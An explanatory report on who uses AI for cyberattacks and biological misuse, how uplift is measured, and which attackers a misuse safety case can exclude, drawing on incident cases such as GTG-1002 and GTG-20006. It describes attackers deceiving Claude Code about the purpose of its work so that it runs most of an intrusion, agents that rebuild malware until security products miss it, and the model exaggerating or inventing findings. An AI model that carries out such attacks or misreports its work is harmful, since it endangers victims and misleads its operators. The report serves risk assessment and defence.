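# State and non-state actors in AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and which of them a misuse safety case can leave out

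## Attackers, uplift and what a misuse safety case claims

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the wishes of the company that built it. Developers try to prevent misuse for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they have pictured different attackers in the two areas. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had left 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work of a hacking campaign to an AI agent (a model that carries out long chains of steps with little supervision), according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In May 2025 Anthropic had released a new model with filters against biological weapons. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the attackers it had in mind as people with a basic technical education,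 such as an undergraduate science degree.

The hacking campaign happened and somebody caught it, whereas the filters rest on a forecast of who might one day try to build a weapon with a model's help. The contrast may therefore reflect a real difference between hacking and biology, or only a difference in how people came to know about each. A developer can't stay neutral on this question, because safeguards have drawbacks. Anthropic concedes that its filters use extra computing power and will sometimes block legitimate work, and a safeguard that stops an amateur may do little against a funded team of specialists. Somebody has to decide which attackers the safeguards must work against and which ones the developer's argument for releasing the model may leave out.

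### Who the attackers are

People who write about hacking mostly sort attackers by motive and employer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, divides hackers into suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals. Thresholds for biological risk are based on attackers' training and money instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. It sets another for models that would let a well-resourced team (for example, one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs) do without a world-leading specialist.

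The contrast between hacking states and amateur biologists is harder to interpret than it looks, because the first group is defined by who employs the attacker and the second by level of skill. A student with a grievance and no training is a politically motivated individual in the cyberattack literature and a novice in the biological misuse literature. Both ways of classifying attackers are needed, and together they give six classes.

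| Class | Skill | Money | Motive | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked group | Usually trained | Government pay or backing | Espionage, disruption | Custom tools, commercial AI models |
| Criminal group | Mixed | Proceeds of crime | Profit | Bought or stolen logins, tools and AI accounts |
| Politically motivated individual | Mixed, often modest | Little | A cause | Public tools, sometimes stolen AI accounts |
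| Novice | Little or none in the field | Little | Any | Public information, AI models open to anyone |
| Expert-backed team | Trained specialists | Moderate | Any, with or without a state | Specialist equipment and suppliers |
| State programme | Its own specialist staff | A government budget | Government policy | Its own facilities |

Some actors are neither novices nor teams. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) puts a novice's budget below $30,000, while Anthropic's example of a team has millions of dollars. A trained scientist working alone with a few thousand dollars fits neither category, and neither does an amateur with half a million.

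A state-linked group and a state programme can be the same people, but the evidence for each is different. Investigators call a hacking group state-linked when they judge, with a stated degree of confidence, that it works for a government or on its behalf. This judgement is called attribution. A state programme has staff, premises and a budget, and outsiders may find traces of those. Anthropic has treated such programmes as a separate case since March 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026).

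These names describe an actor's class, not its skill. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research organisation RAND, grades skill separately, on five levels of "operational capacity". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of scale, running from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The distinction matters more than it used to. Anthropic's investigators wrote in September 2026 that AI had closed much of the gap in labour and tools between state operations and lone operators, so that a sophisticated attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it. That is one company's reading of cases it selected itself, but if this is even roughly right, good tradecraft alone is not enough to attribute an attack to a government.

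### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than with the other tools and help available. For hacking, Anthropic compares the harm an attacker caused with AI to the harm the same attacker would have caused without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. It uses the same idea to limit the scope of its biology filters. When Anthropic switched them on, it said they target help that adds to what is possible without large language models on long, weapons-related tasks, so they are not aimed at single facts that anyone can look up.

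Everything then depends on what "without" means, and the answers differ:

- Murray and colleagues compare against a world where attackers have no AI, or AI too weak to solve even the easiest of their test tasks.
- Anthropic, in its threshold for expert teams, compares against a world that has only the best models of 2023.
- Clymer and colleagues subtract the risk that would exist if the developer did not deploy its assistant. Read literally, that leaves the attacker free to use every rival product.

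If the baseline includes rival AI products, a model's uplift over that baseline will be small whenever one of those products is nearly as good. A developer could therefore truthfully report little uplift from its own model in a year when AI as a whole had made attackers far more dangerous.

Heavy use of a model is a poor guide to uplift. If a military hacking unit has a model write malicious software that its own programmers could have written, the company will log thousands of requests and the unit will save some working days. But if the unit would have broken into the same ministry in the same month anyway, the uplift in harm is close to zero. An amateur who gets one working tool from the model may carry out an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

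In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treated use and uplift as separate questions in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It found that every type of attacker was already using AI to some degree, then forecast the uplift for each type. For writing malicious software, it expected minimal uplift for organised criminals and middling states, and moderate uplift "from low base" for less-skilled hackers. The low base matters because an amateur can improve more than a professional and still be the weaker attacker. The distinction between use and uplift has held up better than some of the forecast. The NCSC expected AI to give little or no help with moving through a network after a break-in, which models now do.

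*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score, from 0 to 100, combined the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated with the rest of the score at only 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated at 0.27. Whether the attacker used a chat window or a coding tool made no statistically significant difference. High-scoring accounts more often asked for help with hands-on work inside a network they had already entered.

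The score doesn't measure uplift, because nobody observed what these attackers would have done without Claude. The researchers also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail. Still, a weak positive correlation only slightly supports the idea that skilled attackers gain more, and it doesn't support the idea that they gain less.

A capable attacker may gain little from AI, but that is not a rule. Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways to gain: attacks that succeed more often, more attacks, and bigger or better-defended victims. A skilled group whose attacks already succeed can still use AI to launch more of them, because it is short of staff time. Across nine modelled scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, the researchers found no consistent tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. Their inputs are judgements by experts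 and by language models standing in for experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The result is a reason not to assume a pattern, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

### How a misuse safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. A misuse safety case covers the risk that people will deliberately use the system to do harm.

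A misuse safety case begins with a claim, which needs to specify a level of risk, such as "People misusing this model will not raise expected deaths from biological attacks by more than a stated number a year." An outsider can at least dispute that claim, whereas "This model is safe" is impossible to check.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of evidence that Google DeepMind can use in a misuse safety case. A developer can show by testing that the model lacks the dangerous ability, in which case it needs no safeguards against that danger. Or the developer can accept that the model has the ability and rely on safeguards tested by a red team, a group whose job is to defeat them. Because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the testers, the paper proposes giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge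 of the safeguards.

How far those advantages make up the difference depends on the attacker. A few skilled contractors are a fair stand-in for an amateur, and probably more capable than one, but they are a poor stand-in for a state agency with a large staff and no deadline. The same test results can therefore be strong evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about state agencies.

A safety case needs a stated scope, meaning the harms, time period and attackers that its argument covers. An excluded attacker class is a kind of attacker explicitly left out of the case, as when Clymer and colleagues confine their worked example to novices. A developer can also exclude attackers without saying so. If it only tests whether its model helps untrained people, its argument does not cover experts, however the claim is worded.

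An attacker left out of a misuse safety case may still be dangerous. The risk from that attacker becomes part of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and the developer should explain why it set that risk aside. Low uplift is a good reason, because releasing the model adds little risk from an attacker who could do as much damage without it. Anthropic gave this reason in the security standard it applied in 2025, which covered theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), not use of the product. The standard left out state programmes that target the company specifically, along with about ten non-state groups of similar strength, because Anthropic judged that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". Anthropic wrote that further testing "should confirm" this, so the exclusion was then based partly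 on a prediction.

Developers may also want to exclude an attacker because no affordable safeguard would stop them. Even when this is true, it doesn't show that the risk is small, and a reader who mistakes it for an argument that the model gives the attacker little uplift will be too reassured.

### Four meanings of "dominate"

When someone writes that states or criminals or novices dominate AI misuse, the word can mean four things. The class may supply most of the attackers who use AI. It may fill most of the reported cases. It may cause most of the total harm done by attackers who use AI, including harm they would have done anyway. Or it may account for most of the harm that AI adds. Here is one year of hacking in an invented country:

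| Class | Attackers using AI | Reported cases | Harm without AI | Harm with AI | Harm added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 2 | $1 million | $3 million | $2 million |
| State-linked groups | 20 | 12 | $40 million | $45 million | $5 million |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 6 | $200 million | $210 million | $10 million |
| Politically motivated individuals | 50 | 3 | $5 million | $30 million | $25 million |

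Each class ranks first on a different measure. Novices make up most of the users, state-linked groups account for more than half of the reports, and criminals cause nearly three quarters of the total harm. Politically motivated individuals make up very little of those three totals, but they account for $25 million of the $42 million in harm that AI adds. The table also shows that a large proportional increase can add less harm than a small one. AI triples the harm from novices, which adds $2 million, while it raises the harm from criminals by 5 percent, which adds $10 million.

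A misuse safety case makes a claim about added harm, so the last column should decide which actors it can leave out. In the invented country, a developer that left out politically motivated individuals because they appear in only three reports would have excluded most of the added harm.

Most real evidence bears on the other columns. Anthropic warns that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, a selection that tends to favor foreign intelligence services over teenagers with phishing kits. Counts of banned accounts come closer to counting users, but they include only those whom one company caught. Victims can sometimes estimate total harm. Nobody can observe added harm directly, because measuring it requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The following sections therefore test each view against all four meanings, since good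 evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The last two meanings are harder still in biology. Developers' biological safeguards are meant to prevent a catastrophe, and one successful attack could do more harm than every failed attempt before it. A class with very few users and no reported cases could still rank first in expected harm.

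## The case that state-linked groups lead AI-enabled hacking

The best argument that states lead AI-enabled hacking is that people hacking for governments carried out the most autonomous and most consequential operations on record, and other attackers followed. This argument doesn't require governments to employ most of the attackers or do most of the damage. Anthropic lent it some support in September 2026, when it wrote that a way of working it had documented in a suspected state-sponsored campaign in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. If states usually go first, developers can study state-linked hackers to learn what criminals will do later.

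### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected that campaign in September 2025 and calls the group behind it GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for actors who abuse AI). The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It built a system that set Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work on many targets at once, and it misled the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected.

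The model did tactical work, which Anthropic put at 80 to 90 percent of the total. People still made the decisions that committed the group to a course of action, perhaps four to six in each hacking campaign by Anthropic's estimate.

| Stage | The model's part | The decision people kept |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| Reconnaissance and preparation | Mapped the targets' systems and looked for weaknesses | Whether to go ahead with a break-in |
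| Moving through the network | Tested stolen logins and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them on sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take away and keep |
| Record-keeping | Wrote up the operation | None reported |

Anthropic reported that in one break-in the model worked for roughly one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator worked for at most a seventh of the total time.

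These figures cover running the attacks, not building the system that ran them. People built that system, and Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the whole operation in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein also guessed that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The clearest gain was therefore in labour. That gain matters least to an intelligence service that can hire ten more hackers, which is one reason to doubt that a lead of this kind would last.

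Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, although the victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

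Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raised the question of whether the group would have broken into more organisations by ordinary methods. Anthropic gave no success rate for comparable campaigns run by people, so there is no baseline for the handful of successful break-ins. A low success rate also matters less when each attempt takes little of an operator's time. If two operators break into four of thirty organisations and ten operators break into eight, the team of two has broken into more organisations per operator.

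### What the critics got right

Outside experts disputed both the claim of autonomy and the claim about China, and their doubts about autonomy have held up less well. Dan Tentler, a security researcher, told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. That doubt was reasonable in November 2025. But CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar system, and within a year several companies had documented agents doing comparable work in real intrusions.

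Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, objected that the attackers had invented nothing. Anthropic's account supports this, since the group relied overwhelmingly on free, openly available hacking tools. But an attacker can gain uplift without new tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made the sharper criticism that readers couldn't tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which standard tools would have done just as well. Anthropic's published account still doesn't settle that. The company also had to correct its summary a day after publishing it, because the model had made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, and not thousands per second.

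The link to the Chinese state is harder to assess. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in it, but its report gave no reasons. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets fitted what he took to be the goals of China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. He also said the group's members mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. According to Klein, Anthropic had further evidence it couldn't disclose.

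Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. The office hours and public holiday suggest that the attackers had regular jobs in China, but those jobs could have been at a private company as easily as at a ministry. The choice of targets is better evidence of a government client, although thieves also target technology companies and financial institutions. Overlap with known state hackers would be the best evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the details. The report also includes a hint that Klein didn't mention. The group seems to have handed its access to other teams once it had what it wanted, which looks more like the work of a large organisation than of a few friends. Overall, an outsider has fair grounds for believing that the attackers were Chinese, but must take Anthropic's word for much of the claim that they worked for the state.

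Investigators usually help outsiders check their findings by publishing indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and computers that other victims can look for on their own networks. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, criticised Anthropic mainly for not publishing any. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. A commercial motive is a reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is sound.

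Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned why Chinese state hackers with access to private models of their own would use a closely watched American one. She concluded that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the group expected to get away with it for a while, as it did. Anthropic's next cases favour the simpler explanation. A Russian espionage group also used Claude, and two rival powers are unlikely to have both chosen to send the same message by letting the same company catch them.

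### A Russian group and two students in Changsha

The Russian group, GTG-20006, is the strongest example for the view that states lead, at least when judged by consequences. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe: ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days taking the kit apart. It took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. In North Africa, it broke into a government technology authority and stole more than 300,000 national identity records.

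The group used AI at every stage, including to build target lists, run phishing campaigns, operate inside some of the victims' networks and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. The most notable use was evading detection. GTG-20006 had agents that checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and rebuilt the software until they no longer did. Attackers normally have to pay to replace software that has been detected, and that expense is one of the few ways defenders can slow them down. Anthropic concluded that the expense had shifted to the defenders, "at least in theory". If so, groups that want to stay inside the same networks for a long time, as spies generally do, gain the most, while a thief who leaves after three hours gains less.

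Anthropic is more guarded about this group's link to Russia than it was in attributing GTG-1002. It described the operators' methods and targets as "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage", and its own attribution as consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the American and British governments place in Russia's foreign intelligence service. The public evidence is nonetheless better than it was for GTG-1002. Anthropic published indicators of compromise this time, and Microsoft had described one of the group's methods, using hotel WiFi to reach guests, in a July 2026 report on activity it called CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft's report is stronger evidence that the activity took place than of who employed the hackers. The targets are better evidence of the employer, because it is hard to think of any customer other than a government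 that would want Ukrainian officials' messages, European diplomats' mail and drone software all at once.

Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a sustained espionage operation by Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha. They targeted roughly fifty organisations in fields including education, energy and finance, along with government agencies in several parts of the world. They obtained bulk student data from an education technology company, reached a retailer's live systems, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Their AI agents also searched security products around the clock for flaws. One search found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the product's maker) in a month.

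Two of the operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

Anthropic never states that GTG-10007 worked for the Chinese government. It comes closest when it notes that a set of collection agents gathered openly available material, such as foreign military doctrine, "aligned with state intelligence priorities". But the operators ran automated searches worldwide and did hands-on hacking only against victims inside China, which is unusual for a foreign intelligence operation. They may have been contractors, trainees, or students building a portfolio for future employers. The published evidence shows only that a state link is possible.

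The case is awkward for the view that states lead, whether or not GTG-10007 worked for the state. If it did, the government relied partly on two people who hadn't finished their degrees for a programme of this size. If it didn't, the operation supports the argument that individuals have caught up.

### Taiwan, July 2026

The most autonomous attack on a government so far raises the same difficulty. In August 2026 Dream, an Israeli AI company, described an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems. According to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by the American security company Tenable, AI agents started from a single government website, mapped 21 connected systems and took over 85 accounts in about four days. They stole more than 2,564 personnel records, and the operation then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Tenable calls the attack "near-autonomous"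 because people had chosen the targets, set the aims and built the system.

Taiwan's government has confirmed less. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs acknowledged AI-assisted attacks from overseas on government agencies and said they had been successfully "handled", as Blanchard and Satter (2026) reported for Reuters. It didn't disclose where the attacks came from, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. Tenable dates the campaign to 1 to 4 July, while HSToday's *Taiwan Government Says It Was Hit by ‘Abnormal’ AI-Assisted Cyberattack* gives the ministry's starting date as 20 July. Tenable and the ministry may be describing different stages of one operation, or one of the dates may be wrong.

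The case for Chinese involvement rests on Dream's analysis alone. The operators wrote to each other in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and the order of their targets matched earlier Chinese intelligence interests in Taiwan. Tenable thought the most likely explanation was a contractor or patriotic volunteer close to the state, with a state operation close behind and somebody else posing as Chinese third. The first explanation covers two kinds of people whom a safety case would need to separate. A contractor hacking to order acts on a government's behalf and counts as state-linked, while a patriotic volunteer who expects neither orders nor payment is a politically motivated individual.

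The software doesn't help decide between them. The attackers built their system from two open-source projects, and around the same time another security firm found a lone Chinese-speaking operator using one of those projects for similar attacks.

### From saving time to running agents

Anthropic's cases come only from its own customers, but other companies' findings also show that state-linked groups started using AI early. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had identified five such groups using OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI closed their accounts. At the time, OpenAI thought its models gave hackers only limited help beyond what ordinary tools could provide.

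Google has published the longest series of reports. Its threat intelligence group sees what people ask of Gemini, Google's model. It also learns from Mandiant, a Google unit that companies call in after a break-in, so its evidence includes attacks that used other companies' models. In January 2025 it found that government-backed groups from more than 20 countries were using Gemini, chiefly to save time on research, code and translation. Iranian groups used it most heavily.

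By November 2025 that description was incomplete. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a new phase in which attackers were using malicious software in live operations that relied on AI to change its behaviour while it ran. The February 2026 edition, which covered the last quarter of 2025, was more restrained and again emphasised productivity, in reconnaissance, in tricking people into giving access, and in writing malicious software. But the May 2026 edition described a move from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use.

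The state-linked examples from May were tentative. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reported that North Korean and Chinese groups were "experimenting" with AI to find and use software flaws. The most advanced example was APT45, a North Korean military group that had used AI to test thousands of exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw). Such testing is tedious, and a military unit with limited staff would plausibly want to automate it, but it still falls short of an agent that runs a campaign.

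Agents became the main subject in the September 2026 edition, as its title, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, indicates. SecurityWeek reported that one Chinese group was trying out AI development tools to build an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them. Criminals were doing similar work. CyberInsider, another security news site, highlighted a financially motivated attacker who took under six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal logins.

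In November 2026 Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the code contained comments in Russian and that data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google named no group or government as responsible. Plenty of Russian speakers hack for money, many of them outside Russia, and a French entertainment site is not an obvious target for an intelligence service. The same Google report described a Chinese-linked group that was still building an automated attack system, probably for espionage.

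The pattern in Google's reports differs a little from the one in Anthropic's. When Google's analysts describe state-linked groups working with AI agents, the groups are mostly experimenting or building. The attack that ran without a human operator was carried out by people Google couldn't connect to any state. Perhaps a government was behind them, but anyone who argues that states lead because they run the most autonomous operations has to explain why the most autonomous one has no known state behind it.

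### Early and capable, but how dominant?

The claim that state-linked groups lead in autonomy was strongest in November 2025, and even then it depended on the threshold for calling an attack autonomous. A few months before GTG-1002, Anthropic had caught a criminal using Claude Code for break-ins. A person directed that work much more closely, so GTG-1002 was a large step up in autonomy from an existing practice. Ten months later, Anthropic ordered its newer cases by how much freedom the attackers gave the model. Criminals and a lone hacktivist gave it the most, running agents that attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. GTG-20006, the Russian group, gave it less because a person chose each target, although some of the group's routine jobs ran on a schedule without anyone watching.

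The claim that state-linked groups carry out the most consequential attacks has held up better, partly because it doesn't depend on how autonomous the AI was. Anthropic warns that autonomy and consequences are separate, and that people directed every step of several of the most serious compromises it found. A drone's vision system stolen during a war could matter more than any number of card details. But the ranking is partly a judgement about which losses count, because there is no common unit for comparing them. Somebody who cares most about military secrets will rank GTG-20006 first, while somebody who counts victims or money may well rank a criminal group above it.

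These cases give almost no evidence of how many attackers are state-linked or how much of the total harm they do, because companies choose to publish the notable ones. They are also weak evidence of how much harm AI adds. Midnight Blizzard was breaking into governments' email before it could have had any help from Claude, and nobody knows which of the drone makers' mailboxes its members would have reached without that help, perhaps a few months later.

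The cases do establish that state-linked groups were using commercial AI models by early 2024, before those models were much help, and that by late 2025 at least one group that Anthropic attributes to a state could run most of a campaign through one. A developer therefore can't leave such groups out of a safety case by assuming that they have better tools of their own and won't use a commercial one. It would have to argue that they gain little from its product, and GTG-20006's self-repairing software makes that harder to argue for long espionage campaigns than for a single break-in.

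## The case that criminals and individuals now matter as much in AI-enabled hacking

People who think criminals and lone activists now matter as much as governments argue that governments looked dominant early on in good part because of who was investigating and publishing cases. Investigators spend years following state-linked groups, and companies publish their most striking cases, which in November 2025 meant GTG-1002. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that by September 2026 John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, thought it safe to assume that every kind of attacker was using AI and benefiting from it. Hultquist singled out criminals, who he expected would gravitate to attacks too fast for defenders to respond to.

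### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

The timing of Anthropic's reports gives this argument some support. In August 2025, three months before the company announced GTG-1002, its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) led with a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation, which Anthropic called GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

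The model looked for ways into networks, collected logins and helped the attacker work inside them. It also handled much of the extortion, choosing which data to steal, studying victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and drafting the ransom notes. Anthropic put the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, though it also wrote that some were higher, and it didn't say whether anyone paid. The stolen files included patients' records and documents covered by American arms-export controls. The extortionist therefore had some military secrets, which are the main reason to rank state espionage above crime.

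Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of an entire criminal team. It is easy to believe that AI replaced the team's labour. It is harder to judge whether AI also replaced skill in this case, because the operator had given the model a written set of preferred methods, so somebody involved knew how to carry out such attacks.

A ransomware seller caught around the same time is a clearer example of AI replacing skill. The seller used internet forums to offer several versions of the software, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 each. Anthropic judged that this person couldn't have written or repaired the essential parts without Claude. If that judgement is right, the sales are closer to pure uplift than anything in the record of GTG-1002, whose operators could have hired more staff. The harm was probably much smaller, though, and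 it depended on what the buyers did next.

The same report described a third group that relied on AI for basic competence, and this group worked for a government. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies, earning money for the regime. Many could not write simple code or correspond professionally in English without help. This was employment fraud, not hacking, but it shows that state-linked actors can be unskilled.

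### From extortion to politics in 2026

A year later criminals were working on a much larger scale. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several operators it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it. The operators had separate tools and habits but similar aims. One of them, a French speaker, gathered exposed logins from 1.8 million Android apps and ran an online shop for stolen payment cards under a name that imitated the French national police.

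The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers. They then posted it on a public website to force a payment. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They said they had gained control over how much current an energy company's car chargers drew in customers' homes, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

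The attacks with the most victims were on companies that hold other companies' data, and no published state-linked case had nearly as many. One affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected sign-in records for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case an affiliate used Claude to speed up a theft that affected thousands of customer organisations.

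But ShinyHunters had carried out several large thefts of this kind before, so these totals can't all count as uplift. Anthropic writes that AI increased the scale and severity of an existing criminal trade, and its evidence is mostly about speed. In one break-in, an affiliate went from one stolen developer login to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The operators often didn't understand the systems they were robbing and left the details to the model. That suggests they could now rob kinds of companies they would once have skipped, but nobody has published figures comparing the same people's thefts before and after they started using AI.

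GTG-50020, a financially motivated Russian speaker, first attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. The attacker took about 26 gigabytes of data from one of them and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, from the victim or from other criminals. The same person or group then broke into an AI company and stole its access keys, which let software use a model at the owner's expense. A further campaign hit about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. According to Anthropic, the attacker was trying to get an unreleased Claude model, and more than a dozen attempts all failed. Some criminals, then, will put real effort into reaching the best model rather than settle for one that is cheap and unguarded.

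The hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) is the most surprising case, because this was one person working alone. In the spring of 2026, a French speaker whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. The attacker stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases, with details of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student application records that included minors. About 140,000 records came from one campaign management platform, and some of them listed people's political opinions.

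The hacktivist combined this with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, including health identity numbers and data from justice systems, and published the result as a search engine on the dark web. Anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement. The financial harm would be very small, but for someone on the list, exposure could be worse than a stolen card number. Anthropic stresses that one person built the whole platform.

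How much of that was uplift depends on how good a programmer this person already was, which is unclear from the published account. The attacker built custom tools and, with Claude's help, worked out how to exploit a previously undocumented flaw. The exploit worked on at least four websites. A talented programmer might have managed some of this alone. The case for uplift rests on the combination, because finding the flaw, running dozens of intrusions and building a polished search engine would normally take several people with different specialities.

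Google's best-known criminal case is narrower, but it shows how little preparation an attack can now take. Somebody broke into an organisation's cloud systems, built a system of AI agents there and used it to compromise thousands of logins at other organisations, all in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions, and the system fixed its own faults while it ran. A stolen login doesn't mean a company was robbed, since many thieves sell logins on or never use them.

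Criminals have also built attacks on flaws that the software's maker didn't know about, which was once done mostly by governments and specialised firms. According to SiliconANGLE, Google's May 2026 report documented the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a working attack of this kind.

### Why cheaper attacks might help criminals most

Anthropic's analysts make an economic argument for expecting more of this. They write that autonomy lowers the cost and skill an attack requires but leaves the potential payoff about the same, so targets that weren't worth the trouble become worth attacking.

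Suppose an extortionist expects to collect an average of $5,000 from each small firm attacked, counting those that refuse to pay, and a break-in takes $8,000 worth of skilled labour. The attack would lose money, so the firm is safe. If AI cuts the labour cost to $1,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,000, and there are far more small firms than banks. An intelligence service is after particular secrets, so it would often have paid the $8,000 anyway.

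The argument is a reason to expect profit-seeking attackers to account for much of the harm that AI adds, even if state-linked groups remain better at hacking. It is weaker for hacktivists, who have no revenue to compare with their costs, although an activist working alone in their spare time also benefits from cheaper labour. It also leaves out competition. If many criminals attack the same small firms, each may earn less, and repeated thefts may lead firms to buy better protection. For now the prediction fits cases such as GTG-50014, but analysts formed it after seeing those cases, so the fit isn't an independent test.

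### Six groups in one report

The cyber section of Anthropic's September 2026 report gives labels to six groups active in the period it covers. Sorted into classes, they look like this:

| Group | Class | Main result reported |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | State-linked group | Stolen mail and drone software |
| GTG-10007 | Espionage, with no stated government employer | Stolen student and citizen records |
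| GTG-50014 | Criminal group | Bulk data theft and extortion |
| GTG-50020 | Criminal group | Data theft, then attacks on about thirty AI companies |
| GTG-50021 | Criminal group | Stolen Claude logins, sold to resellers |
| GTG-50029 | Politically motivated individual | Access to at least 14 political and related organisations |

The Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking members of GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave customers a different model, and stole the customers' real Claude logins to resell.

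Four of the six groups are non-state, or five if GTG-10007 had no government behind it. This is good evidence that states aren't the only ones using AI for hacking, but poor evidence of how much of it each kind of actor does. With only six groups, adding or dropping one changes the proportions a lot, and GTG-50014 is a single entry for several criminals who could each have had their own. Anthropic also favored notable cases, so a criminal doing what thousands of others do would not have made the list.

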